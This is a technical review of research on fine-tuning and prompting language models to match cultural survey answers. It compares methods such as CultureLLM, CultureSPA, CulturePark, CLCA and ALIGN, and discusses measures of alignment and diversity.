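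Averages can hide whether people in a country agree. To address this, *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) proposes using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating a group's shared answers when no answer key exists. The method assumes that people who know the shared culture well tend to agree with one another.

The method begins by calculating how closely each pair of respondents' answers match. From these correlations it derives a competence score $c_n$ for each respondent $n$, which is higher for people whose answers fit the main pattern. The consensus answer to question $m$ is an average of everyone's answers $R_{nm}$, weighted by competence:

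$$\tilde{y}_m = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n}, \qquad \mathrm{VE} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}$$

VE, the variance explained, measures the strength of the consensus. The $\lambda$ values are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each one measures how much of the agreement a separate pattern accounts for, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. A VE near 1 means a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the agreement.

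Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to WVS answers from ten countries and to answers from ten models, each given six prompts. They compared the consensus answers of people and models, and subtracted the human VE from the models' VE. A positive difference means the models agreed with each other more than people did. The table shows averages for five countries with low ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and five with high diversity, such as Malaysia.

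| Subject | Same consensus, low diversity | Difference in VE | Same consensus, high diversity | Difference in VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | +0.18 | 100% | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 | 80% | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 | 36% | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 | 44% | −0.03 |

Models usually reached the same consensus as people on religion and corruption, but made it look stronger than it is. They also agreed with each other on science and technology, but their answers often differed from the human consensus. In the less diverse countries, people agreed about happiness but the models did not. A single similarity score would not separate these problems, which need different corrections.

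The models' side of the comparison consists of 60 sets of answers from ten models, so its VE mostly shows whether different models agree. But a developer would want to know whether one model can reproduce the variety in a population. The theory suits norms and shared knowledge better than divisive questions such as abortion, on which a country may have no consensus. Because the models still answer survey questions, changes in format could affect these results too.

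### Which findings hold up

One of researchers' three main replies to the criticism of survey scores is to compare full distributions of answers, as Durmus and colleagues do, instead of averages or majority choices. This doesn't solve the problem of format, since reversing the order of the options can change the whole distribution.

Researchers can also ask each question many times. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, gave significantly different results from repeated sampling. When the model reasoned before answering, fewer samples were needed for stable estimates. Khan and colleagues ran each question three times at a setting meant to remove randomness, so some of the instability they found might shrink with repeated sampling, but the effects of option wording and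 order would remain.

The third reply is to use tasks closer to what people ask chatbots to do, such as scenarios or open-ended writing. Masoud and colleagues' failed soft prompt shows why this matters. But these tests have their own weaknesses, because language models often write the scenarios or judge the answers.

The most reliable survey finding is that models lean towards Western, English-speaking countries when the prompt names no country. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* confirmed this general pattern across a dozen models but found that a model's exact position is often indistinguishable from noise. Changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by 2.4 units on the cultural map. If the units are comparable, that is more than the average gain of 0.8 to 1.4 that Eren and colleagues got from naming a country. The pattern is less uniform on Hofstede's survey, where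 Luther and Brown found five of eight models closest to the United States but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 closest to Iran.

The finding that models understate differences between societies is also robust. In the study of everyday norms, researchers varied the question and the response scale, and models understated the differences in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Naming a country usually helps on average, across different models and surveys. Small differences between two prompts, or a ranking of countries from one set of questions, are much less reliable.

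### What a prompt can draw on

All these methods use their starting model as it is. A prompt or steering vector can change which of the model's existing abilities and associations influence an answer, but it adds no lasting knowledge. This can still be useful. Masoud and colleagues used soft prompts to raise a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on questions about Saudi culture from 26% to 47% without changing its weights. They conclude that the prompt drew out knowledge the model already had.

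Chat training also limits the model's answers. Dang and colleagues found that Llama refused 10% of direct survey questions when the prompt named a country and 30% when it gave a detailed profile. A more detailed description of a culture therefore can't be relied on to overcome behavior learned in chat training.

Some of these methods also rely on chat models in other ways. GPT-OSS 120B wrote Eren and colleagues' best prompts, Gemini wrote the steering scenarios, and OpenAI's models judged the soft prompts. If those models share the target model's assumptions about a country, optimisation may reinforce them and testing may not reveal the error.

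When a model has learned little about a country, the prompt has to supply the missing information, as Choenni and Shutova's did with survey answers. The model can use that information only while it is in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on the same kind of answers stores it in the weights.

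## Fine-tuning on survey answers with CultureLLM and CultureSPA

The main obstacle to fine-tuning on survey answers is that surveys provide very little training data. The WVS, for example, has fewer than 300 questions. Two methods from 2024 generate more. CultureLLM rewords survey questions and keeps a population's real answers, while CultureSPA has a chat model write new questions and answer them as people from different countries.

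### CultureLLM

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) began with 50 WVS questions on seven subjects, including religion, migration, security and politics. It covered nine cultures, defined by language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Each question has one answer per culture, based on the average survey response. The Arabic answers combine data from Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish answers data from Mexico and Argentina. The English answers come from the United States.

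The method multiplies the questions and leaves the answers alone:

1. GPT-4 rewrites each question several times with a different sentence structure.
2. A filter compares the meaning of each new version with the original, using numerical representations from BERT, an older language model. It keeps only close matches.
3. A program marks the words it could replace, GPT-4 suggests synonyms that fit the context, and the program swaps some of them in at random. The filter then checks the results again.
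4. The researchers fine-tune a chat model on the original and reworded questions, each paired with the culture's original answer.

Each of the 50 questions has five rewritings, and each rewriting has two versions, which adds 500 questions, all in English. The method's main attraction is that GPT-4 does not supply the answers attributed to Arabs or Koreans.

Rewording can still change a question's meaning. One original question asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, and a reworded version shown in the paper asks about "the hope to bring vanity to my parents". Someone could agree with the first and reject the second, but both have the same answer in the training data. Such errors may be uncommon, since 50 people who compared 100 pairs of original and reworded questions rated their similarity at 4.60 out of 5 on average.

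Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's online service for about $6 per model. They made a separate model for each culture and one combined model, CultureLLM-One, whose prompt names the culture.

The CultureLLM models were tested on 59 datasets with 68,607 samples in the nine languages. Most of the tasks are content moderation, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, hateful or spam. They were scored by F1, which rises when a model catches more offensive comments and falls when it flags more harmless ones. On average, the single-culture models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and did about as well as GPT-4. CultureLLM-One beat GPT-3.5 by just over 4%. Results in Korean showed no clear improvement.

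The rewording seems to matter. Fine-tuning on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, while adding 500 reworded questions helped on most. With 1,000 reworded questions, performance fell on every task. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2 70B Chat, and the average gain was only 2.17%.

It is less clear why answers to 50 opinion questions should help a model recognise Turkish spam. The paper explains this with a theory from psychology that people's behaviour tends to follow their attitudes. On this view, a model that has learned Turkish attitudes should also judge comments more like Turkish people do. But the researchers never checked whether the fine-tuned models matched Turkish survey answers on questions outside the training data.

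The models may instead have learned to commit to an answer. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 often discussed a comment from several sides, or declined to judge it without context, while CultureLLM usually gave a clear opinion. Because a moderation test accepts only a label, training on hundreds of examples that each require one short answer could improve the score regardless of which country the answers came from.

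### A retest on open models

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for that second possibility. They used CultureLLM's reworded survey data and the same moderation tests, and added Greek as a tenth culture. They worked with the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each culture, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

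Fine-tuning raised the base Llama model's average F1 from 23.8 to 27.2. The chat version went from 30.0 to 28.0 in one comparison and averaged 29.6 over three runs, so fine-tuning did not help it and may have hurt it slightly. But the chat version's share of invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions, fell from 21.2% to 10.8%. Gemma's fell from 11.8% to zero, as did Qwen's from 6.8%. Survey training had taught the models to answer in the required form, but Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that it did not necessarily improve their grasp of cultural values.

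They also checked whether each adapter did best on its own culture's tests. If $M_{j,i}$ is the F1 score of the adapter trained on culture $j$ and tested on culture $i$, their measure is

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

The score is 1 if no adapter beats a culture's own on that culture's tests. For the Llama chat model it was 0.76, so the matching adapter scored on average about a quarter below the best of the ten.

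Adilazuarda and colleagues interpret this as homogenisation, meaning that the adapters fail to preserve the differences between cultures. The measure doesn't quite support that reading, because ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1. A low score shows that the adapters do differ, but that training on Korean answers gives no special advantage with Korean comments. That is still a serious problem for a method meant to make a model more Korean.

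Survey training also lowered average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in school and university subjects, from 35.1 to 33.6 for the base Llama model and from 45.4 to 42.8 for the chat model. The paper's text describes the chat model's result as an improvement, but its numbers show a decline. The base model's score also depended heavily on the culture, and was 48.7 after training on Bengali answers and 19.7 after training on Turkish ones.

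Training on Turkish opinions about work and religion more likely changed how the model responds to multiple-choice questions than erased its knowledge of subjects like chemistry. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained Gemma only on Wikipedia articles or only on descriptions of social norms, its MMLU score fell to about 8, far below the 25 or so expected from random guessing among four options. To score that low, the model must have been giving unusable answers.

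As a remedy, they mixed the survey data with two kinds of narrative: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate a country's norms.

| Chat model | Training data | C-DIST | Moderation F1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
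| Gemma 2 9B | Survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All three | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All three | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adding NormAd to the survey data greatly improved Llama's moderation score but hardly changed those of the other two models. It raised C-DIST for all three, though only slightly for Gemma and Qwen. Adding Wikipedia as well gave Llama and Gemma their best factual scores, but C-DIST fell to or below the survey-only level. Adding these sources is therefore only a partial remedy, and the best mixture depends on the model and what the developer wants from it.

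### CultureSPA

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) introduced CultureSPA, which, unlike CultureLLM, uses no survey answers in training. Naming a country in the prompt already brings a chat model's answers closer to that country's. CultureSPA is meant to strengthen this effect by training the model on its own output.

They used Llama 3 8B Instruct for every step:

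1. The model wrote 1,000 new questions on each of 13 subjects, with WVS questions and its own earlier questions as examples. After the researchers removed 153 faulty questions, 12,847 remained.
2. The model answered each question once with no country in the prompt, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. The researchers kept a country's answer only if it differed from the answer with no country named.
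4. They fine-tuned the model on the answers they had kept, with the country still named in the prompt.

One generated question asks whether people facing a moral dilemma should rely on their own moral compass, religious teachings or their community's values. Suppose the model picks the moral compass both by default and when answering as a Canadian, but picks religious teachings when answering as a Nigerian. Only the Nigerian answer, which differs from the default, goes into the training data.

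About 27% of the answers passed this test, leaving 62,127 training examples. More of these came from Asian and African countries than from Western ones, and very few came from the United States. This fits the finding that chat models' default answers are already close to American ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the 260 WVS questions, scoring how close it came to each country's most common answers on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt named the country, fine-tuning raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. Scores rose for 14 of the 18 countries, including Kenya by 2.6 points and Nigeria by 2.4. They fell by 1.5 points for Ethiopia and by less for Germany, China and New Zealand.

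These gains are modest, and a longer prompt achieved slightly more without any training. With a prompt to consider which cultures the target country resembles and which it differs from, the original model scored 67.50. Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together. When the prompt also included the survey examples that Choenni and Shutova proposed, the original model scored 67.66 and the fine-tuned one 69.11.

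In a comparison with equal amounts of data, training on answers that changed with the country helped most, and training on randomly chosen answers helped less. Training on answers that stayed the same made the model match Asian and African countries less well. Xu and colleagues argue that an answer the model gives regardless of country probably reflects its general bias, while one that changes with the country probably reflects knowledge of that country.

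But a shifted answer can be a stereotype. No step in the method compares the model's portrayal of Nigerians with what Nigerians think, so fine-tuning reinforces both accurate and inaccurate assumptions. The higher survey scores suggest that the accurate ones outweigh the inaccurate ones for most countries, though Ethiopia may be an exception.

A single CultureSPA model trained on all 18 countries scored 67.29, while separate models for each country averaged 66.75. CultureLLM had the opposite result, with separate models working better. Xu and colleagues suggest that the joint CultureSPA model learned how cultures relate to one another, but it was also trained on about 18 times as many examples as each separate model.

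Li and colleagues tested CultureLLM on moderation and open-ended questions but not on survey answers. Xu and colleagues tested CultureSPA's cultural alignment only on survey answers.

### Higher alignment, less diversity

An average score can rise while a model loses the ability to tell people apart. *Aligned but Flattened*, co-written by one of CultureSPA's developers, measured both effects in six chat models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The test used 31 WVS questions, each in three wordings, and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

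The researchers fine-tuned each model on the answers of 20 other people per country, 24,324 examples in all. These were individuals' answers, whereas CultureLLM uses one answer for a whole culture. They then compared answers with a measure called soft accuracy. For two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ on an ordered scale with $k$ options, it is

$$\mathrm{SA}(y_i, y_j) = 1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{k - 1}$$

If the options have no order, the score is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answer and the answer of the real person it simulates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. The paper multiplies both by 100.

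Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The table shows how diversity changed. Among the real respondents, diversity was 37.9.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning without US and Australian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
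| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The models' answers varied too little before fine-tuning, and afterwards they were nearly the same for everyone. Real respondents used an average of 3.61 different options per question, compared with 2.06 to 2.66 for the original models and 1.06 to 1.71 for the fine-tuned ones.

Removing the American and Australian answers, about 15% of the training data, reduced diversity further in four of the six models and increased it slightly in the two Llama models. The flattening therefore doesn't depend on those two countries' answers making the models' answers for other countries more like theirs.

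For each model, the researchers also looked at the Nigerian group it represented worst. Fine-tuning on all 14 countries raised three models' scores for these groups and lowered the other three, one of them barely. Without the American and Australian data, all six models did worse than before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5's score fell from 51.5 to 39.2. Because the researchers chose these groups for their low scores, the figures don't describe Nigerians generally, but they show that a model's average can rise while its results get worse for some people.

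### Why giving one answer scores well

On a question about how often people attend religious services, 39% of respondents chose the most common of seven options. Suppose the other shares were 20%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 5% and 3%, and that only exact matches count. A model that always gives the most common answer will match 39% of people. Now take a model that gives each answer as often as people do. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

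$$0.39^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.23$$

The second model reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly and scores 23%, against 39% for the first model, which gives everyone the same answer. Two of the second model's simulated people would disagree about 77% of the time, as two real people would, while the first model's would never disagree. The second model can't score higher than the first for any split of answers, because $\sum_i p_i^2$ can't exceed the largest share.

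A model could avoid the problem by predicting each person's answer correctly, which would give it both perfect alignment and the diversity of human answers. But seven facts about a person are usually weak predictors of how often that person attends services. When a model can't tell which people hold the less common views, it scores best by always guessing the most common answer.

On ordered scales, partial credit favours the median answer, the one with no more than half of people on either side. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all of the fine-tuned models gave "do not trust very much" for every person. The paper describes this as a strategic choice close to most people's answers. The table tests that description, using the shares the paper reports and assuming that the remaining 3.9% chose "trust completely".

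| How the model answers | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always "trust somewhat" | 0.79 |
| Always "do not trust very much" | 0.74 |
| In the same proportions as people | 0.73 |

"Trust somewhat" is both the most common answer and the median, and it would have scored higher, so the models' choice was not strategic. Even so, giving the same wrong answer for everybody scored slightly better than accurately representing the population.

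### Two explanations for the loss of diversity

*Aligned but Flattened* proposes that the cause is low-rank bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions in which their internal activity varies along few independent directions. According to this hypothesis, an already extensively trained model has little room left for new cultural distinctions, so fine-tuning keeps the strongest pattern in the data and discards the weaker ones.

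To look for signs of this, the researchers listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original neurons remained on the list after fine-tuning. In most models, the number of new neurons on the list was less than half the original total, and in Qwen2.5 it was only a quarter.

The models' internal activity changed and narrowed. But any model that gives nearly the same answer to everyone might show narrower activity, whatever the cause, and the researchers did not compare these models with ones fine-tuned on unrelated data. They present the analysis as an interpretation of the trade-off rather than proof of its cause.

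A simpler explanation is that the models learned reasonable probabilities but the test discarded most of that information. The test used greedy decoding, so a model always gave its most probable option. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns the most common answer a probability of 45% for a young Nigerian woman and 35% for an elderly Russian man, with every other option lower. It has learned that the two differ, but greedy decoding gives the same answer for both, so the measured diversity is zero.

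The original models' answers varied more with the same decoding, so decoding can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning must have weakened the influence of each person's description. That would be reasonable if the descriptions do little to predict the answers in the data. The original models may have relied on stereotypes, which made their simulated people differ from one another without matching real people any better.

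Some of the results don't fit either explanation well. The fine-tuned Gemma model used barely more than one option per question, yet it chose the most common human answer only 47.6% of the time. Without the American and Australian data, Qwen3 mostly gave an answer about religious services that only 6% of people had chosen. A model that had learned the true share of each answer would pick the most common one under greedy decoding, and a model that keeps only the strongest pattern should pick it too.

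The training sample may be responsible. It contained only 20 people per country, and the researchers deliberately selected varied answers, so the most common answer in the training data was not necessarily the most common one in the test. They report that no answer position dominated the training data, but they counted positions across all questions together. Each question could still have had one dominant answer if the position of that answer varied between questions.

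The models' probabilities could help distinguish the two explanations. If low-rank bias is the cause, a fine-tuned model should put nearly all of its probability on one option. If decoding is mostly responsible, the probabilities should still resemble the human shares, and sampling answers from them should restore much of the variety. *Aligned but Flattened* reports only greedy answers, which leaves the question open. Decoding, the simpler explanation, seems more likely to account for most of the loss, because always choosing the most probable answer causes some flattening even in a model that has learned the shares perfectly.

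Other survey-trained models aim at the whole distribution directly. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) does this for countries, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) for groups such as people in the southern United States. Both train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i P_{\text{human}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

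where $P_{\text{human}}(i)$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$. For the seven shares above, a model that gave the top answer a probability of 94% and each of the others 1% would have a loss of about 1.17. A model with the true shares would have a loss of 0. The objective therefore penalises the concentration that soft accuracy rewards.

Both methods also use LoRA, which restricts the change in a model's weights to a low rank. Measuring the diversity of their models' answers with the method from *Aligned but Flattened* would be a good test of that paper's hypothesis. If the answers kept a realistic spread, a limit on rank alone could not explain the collapse in diversity.

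There is also some evidence that a model can give uniform answers and still represent cultures differently. *The Wedge Questions* reports that chat training makes a model's text more uniform but appears to sharpen the differences between cultures in its internal representations. That result concerns general chat training, so it doesn't settle how fine-tuning on survey answers affects those representations.

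### Whether alignment has to reduce diversity

Among the six original models in *Aligned but Flattened*, those with higher alignment had much lower diversity, with a correlation of −0.91. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only −0.12 across 18 models, including several from 2026, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate relationship in either direction. Each model answered 223 WVS questions for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, with the country named in the prompt.

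The different targets may explain much of this. *Aligned but Flattened* compares a model with individuals, so any variation that the model can't match to the right person lowers its score. *Beyond Alignment* compares it with the most common answer in each country. A model can therefore score well by capturing only how countries differ, and larger differences between its answers don't lower its score if they are correct.

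None of the 18 models was as diverse as the real countries, which scored 44.1 on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1, but some other models matched the countries' answers better. Grok 3 had high alignment but a diversity of only 25.2. Newer models were not reliably more diverse, since GPT-5.4 scored 25.1 and the older GPT-5 mini scored 31.4. Random variation between runs also contributed to every model's score, so the real shortfall is probably larger.

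Using a different model for each country improved both diversity and alignment. One such combination gained 3.2 points of diversity and 1.2 of alignment over a comparable single model, so more alignment doesn't always mean less diversity, at least between countries.

CultureSPA gave a similar result. For each pair of countries, Xu and colleagues compared the similarity of the model's answers with the similarity of the real survey answers. The original model had blurred the difference between Western countries and a group of countries in South America, Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa, and fine-tuning made it clearer. This may be because CultureSPA trains only on answers that change from the model's default when a country is named.

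CultureSPA and *Beyond Alignment* both measure differences between countries and represent each country by one typical person. A model could distinguish Nigeria from New Zealand perfectly and still portray all Nigerians as agreeing with each other. CultureLLM's data has the same limitation, because each question has only one correct answer per culture. Neither the CultureLLM paper nor the CultureSPA paper measures disagreement within a country.

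### What the methods take from chat models

The table sets out each method's dependence on ChatGPT-era training.

| Method | Starting model | Training text | Judge | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | GPT-3.5, or Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-4 rewords questions; answers come from the survey | Language models helped cultural experts choose the 50 questions | SFT |
| CultureSPA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The same model writes the questions and answers | The model's own change of answer decides what to keep | SFT |
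| *Aligned but Flattened* | Six chat models | Individual survey answers | None | SFT |
| *From Surveys to Narratives* | Three chat models and one base model | CultureLLM's data, NormAd and Wikipedia | Only through CultureLLM's data | SFT |

Almost all the experiments began with chat models. The exception is the base Llama model that Adilazuarda and colleagues tested. Survey training improved it but not the chat version, perhaps because chat training had already taught that version much of what the survey data could teach.

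None of the four uses preference tuning. Their objective contains no ranking of answers and no penalty for departing from a reference model, so neither can have caused the loss of diversity during fine-tuning. *Aligned but Flattened* did not test DPO or PPO, and notes that these might affect diversity differently.

CultureSPA depends most on its starting model. When Xu and colleagues replaced the 260 example questions with one for each subject, the fine-tuned model scored 67.28, almost the same as before. Nearly everything it learned came from Llama 3. This makes the method easy to extend to any country, but it can't correct errors in Llama 3's information about that country. CultureLLM adds information from outside the model, but only the answers to 50 questions, and the rest comes from GPT-3.5's existing associations.

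## Fine-tuning on simulated conversations and on word associations

Survey answers alone give a model little training data on the reasons behind them. Two methods, CulturePark and CLCA, have chat models write conversations that include those reasons. A third, ALIGN, trains on words that native speakers associate with one another and uses no model-written text.

### Conversations between simulated people

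Three of CultureLLM's developers also worked on its successor, CulturePark. Li, Teney and colleagues (2024), in *CulturePark*, covered the same eight non-English cultures as CultureLLM. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers took 4,100 pairs of a question and a culture's answer from the WVS and Pew surveys.
2. GPT-3.5 played both people in an English conversation about each question. One was always Lily, an American, and the other came from the target culture, such as Abdul for Arabic. The prompt told them to keep to their culture's answer.
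3. GPT-4 extracted the second person's opinions and kept those that followed from the survey answer. It dropped irrelevant opinions, and rewrote and rechecked contradictory ones.
4. A program grouped opinions with similar meanings and kept one from each group, leaving 41,000 samples.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each culture.

The survey gives only "Strongly agree" as the Arabic answer to whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The conversations add reasons, for example that pleasing parents and elders shows respect and love.

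The main test was content moderation, with 41 datasets and 48,895 samples. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in five cultures and came close in the other three. The table shows how average F1 changed in four cultures as the researchers added each step.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-3.5) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
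| After GPT-4's check | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Most of the gain came from the unchecked opinions. Conversation also seemed to work better than asking for opinions directly, since training on GPT-3.5's conversations helped more than training on ten reasons GPT-4 listed for each survey answer. But Li and colleagues describe filtering only the conversations, so GPT-4's checks may explain part of that advantage.

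These scores have the same weakness as CultureLLM's, since a model can do better at moderation just by committing to a label. At least one of the five datasets in the Korean test consists of English posts from Reddit. The researchers also adjusted the number of passes through the training data for each culture, from 2 for Korean to 12 for Arabic, to improve performance, and they mention no separate data for choosing it. If they used the test data, the scores are too high.

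A small study tested whether the models could teach people about a culture. Twenty-four participants each talked to either a CulturePark model or GPT-4 about one culture, then answered Hofstede's survey as an exam. The CulturePark group's answers were closer to the culture's real scores, with an average distance of 176 compared with 216 for the GPT-4 group. The CulturePark group also rated the experience higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.

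Only two people studied each culture with each model, and the outline for their conversations covered much of the exam, including whether it is bad to have two bosses. Both groups also did badly. If all six of Hofstede's scores stay between 0 and 100, the largest possible distance is about 245, and the people studying Bengali culture exceeded that. The participants' comments may be more informative than their exam results. Many found GPT-4 vague and said it stayed neutral even when told to answer as someone from the culture. CulturePark seems to have reduced that tendency, though it may not have taught the model much about Bengali culture.

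### Role-played social situations

*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CLCA, which trains models on everyday encounters instead of debates about survey questions. The method draws on research into how people acquire a culture by imitating others and understanding their intentions.

GPT-4 adapted social situations to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, for example by moving a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Llama 3.1 70B then played both people in each scene, who had private goals. Its instructions described the country using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map. China, for example, was "highly hierarchical, moderately collective". GPT-4 judged the quality and cultural fit of each conversation, and the researchers discarded those it confidently rated as bad. That left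 509 conversations, from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom.

A language model then described the intention behind each turn. In one Chinese scene, a security guard directs a tourist to a restroom and offers to escort him there. The stated intention is to show respect, "as is customary in Chinese culture", especially towards an older person. The researchers trained smaller chat models to continue the conversations and to infer such intentions.

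They tested seven models on 44 WVS questions about social values and norms, using the profiles of 1,000 real respondents per country. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of simulated and real answers, and how often a model gave the same answer as the person it simulated. The divergence fell for six of the seven models. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 0.601 to 0.511, while Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.482 to 0.488. Llama's divergence after training was still higher than Qwen's before training.

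The paper's main strength is its controls. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on several alternatives.

| Training data | Divergence | Individual answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Full CLCA | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| CLCA without GPT-4's filter | 0.564 | 36.1% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6% |
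| Conversations about Wikipedia facts | 0.601 | 32.4% |
| Role-play about cultural facts | 0.613 | 31.5% |

Fine-tuning on factual knowledge about a culture had almost no effect, whereas fine-tuning on social conversations with stated intentions clearly helped. Social conversations alone also reduced the divergence, but conversations about mathematics reduced it by nearly two thirds as much. Longer mathematics conversations gave no improvement, so changes of this size may be mostly noise. Full CLCA reduced the divergence much more, though it also had the model learn two tasks from each conversation, which meant more training.

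None of the controls used another country's conversations. If Llama had matched German answers just as well after training on Mexican conversations, the gain would have had little to do with German culture. The results don't rule this out. Llama improved more for Germany and the United Kingdom than for China, and it had started further from British answers than from Chinese ones.

Fewer refusals could also account for some of the gain. Liu and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer, and a model that has practised playing characters may refuse less often. They don't report each model's refusal rate, which would settle this.

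### Word associations from native speakers

*ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2026) uses human responses instead of simulated people. In a word association task, people see a cue word and reply with the first words that come to mind. For "red", Americans tend to give words like "danger" and "stop", while Chinese people tend to give words like "happiness" and "luck". *ALIGN* takes its data from the Small World of Words project, using the American part of the English collection and 2 million responses to about 10,000 cues from 40,000 people in mainland China.

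They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, both finished chat models, in two separate ways. In SFT, the model saw a cue and learned to write the list of words people had given, with the most common first. The other way used PPO. The model received ten associated words in random order and had to rank them by how often people had given them. Its reward was the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one:

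$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks. With ten words, a perfect ranking gets a reward of 1 and a reversed one gets −1. Swapping two neighboring words in a perfect ranking only lowers the reward to 0.99, while swapping the first and last lowers it to 0.02.

The paper calls this preference optimization, but the "preference" is how often people gave each word. Nobody compared answers or said which was better, and a formula replaces the reward model.

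The researchers held back a tenth of the cues for testing. After SFT, the first five words each model gave overlapped much more with people's most common responses.

| Model | American, before | American, after | Chinese, before | Chinese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4% | 87.5% | 26.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 76.1% | 48.1% | 68.9% |

PPO improved ranking only slightly. Llama's correlation with Chinese rankings, for example, rose from 0.211 to 0.226.

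The researchers then gave the models 221 WVS questions. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from each country's answers, where lower is better. Models trained on American associations answered in English, and models trained on Chinese associations answered in Chinese.

| Model | Training | Distance from US answers | Distance from Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.324 | 0.459 |
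| Llama | SFT | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Llama | PPO | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| Qwen | None | 0.388 | 0.415 |
| Qwen | SFT | 0.355 | 0.325 |
| Qwen | PPO | 0.353 | 0.374 |

Seven of the eight trained models moved closer to the target country's answers. The exception, Llama after SFT on American associations, moved away from American answers. The best results for China were about as good as those of models with around 70 billion parameters without this training. Refusals can't explain these gains, because the test used only the probabilities of the answer options.

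### Why associations might change survey answers

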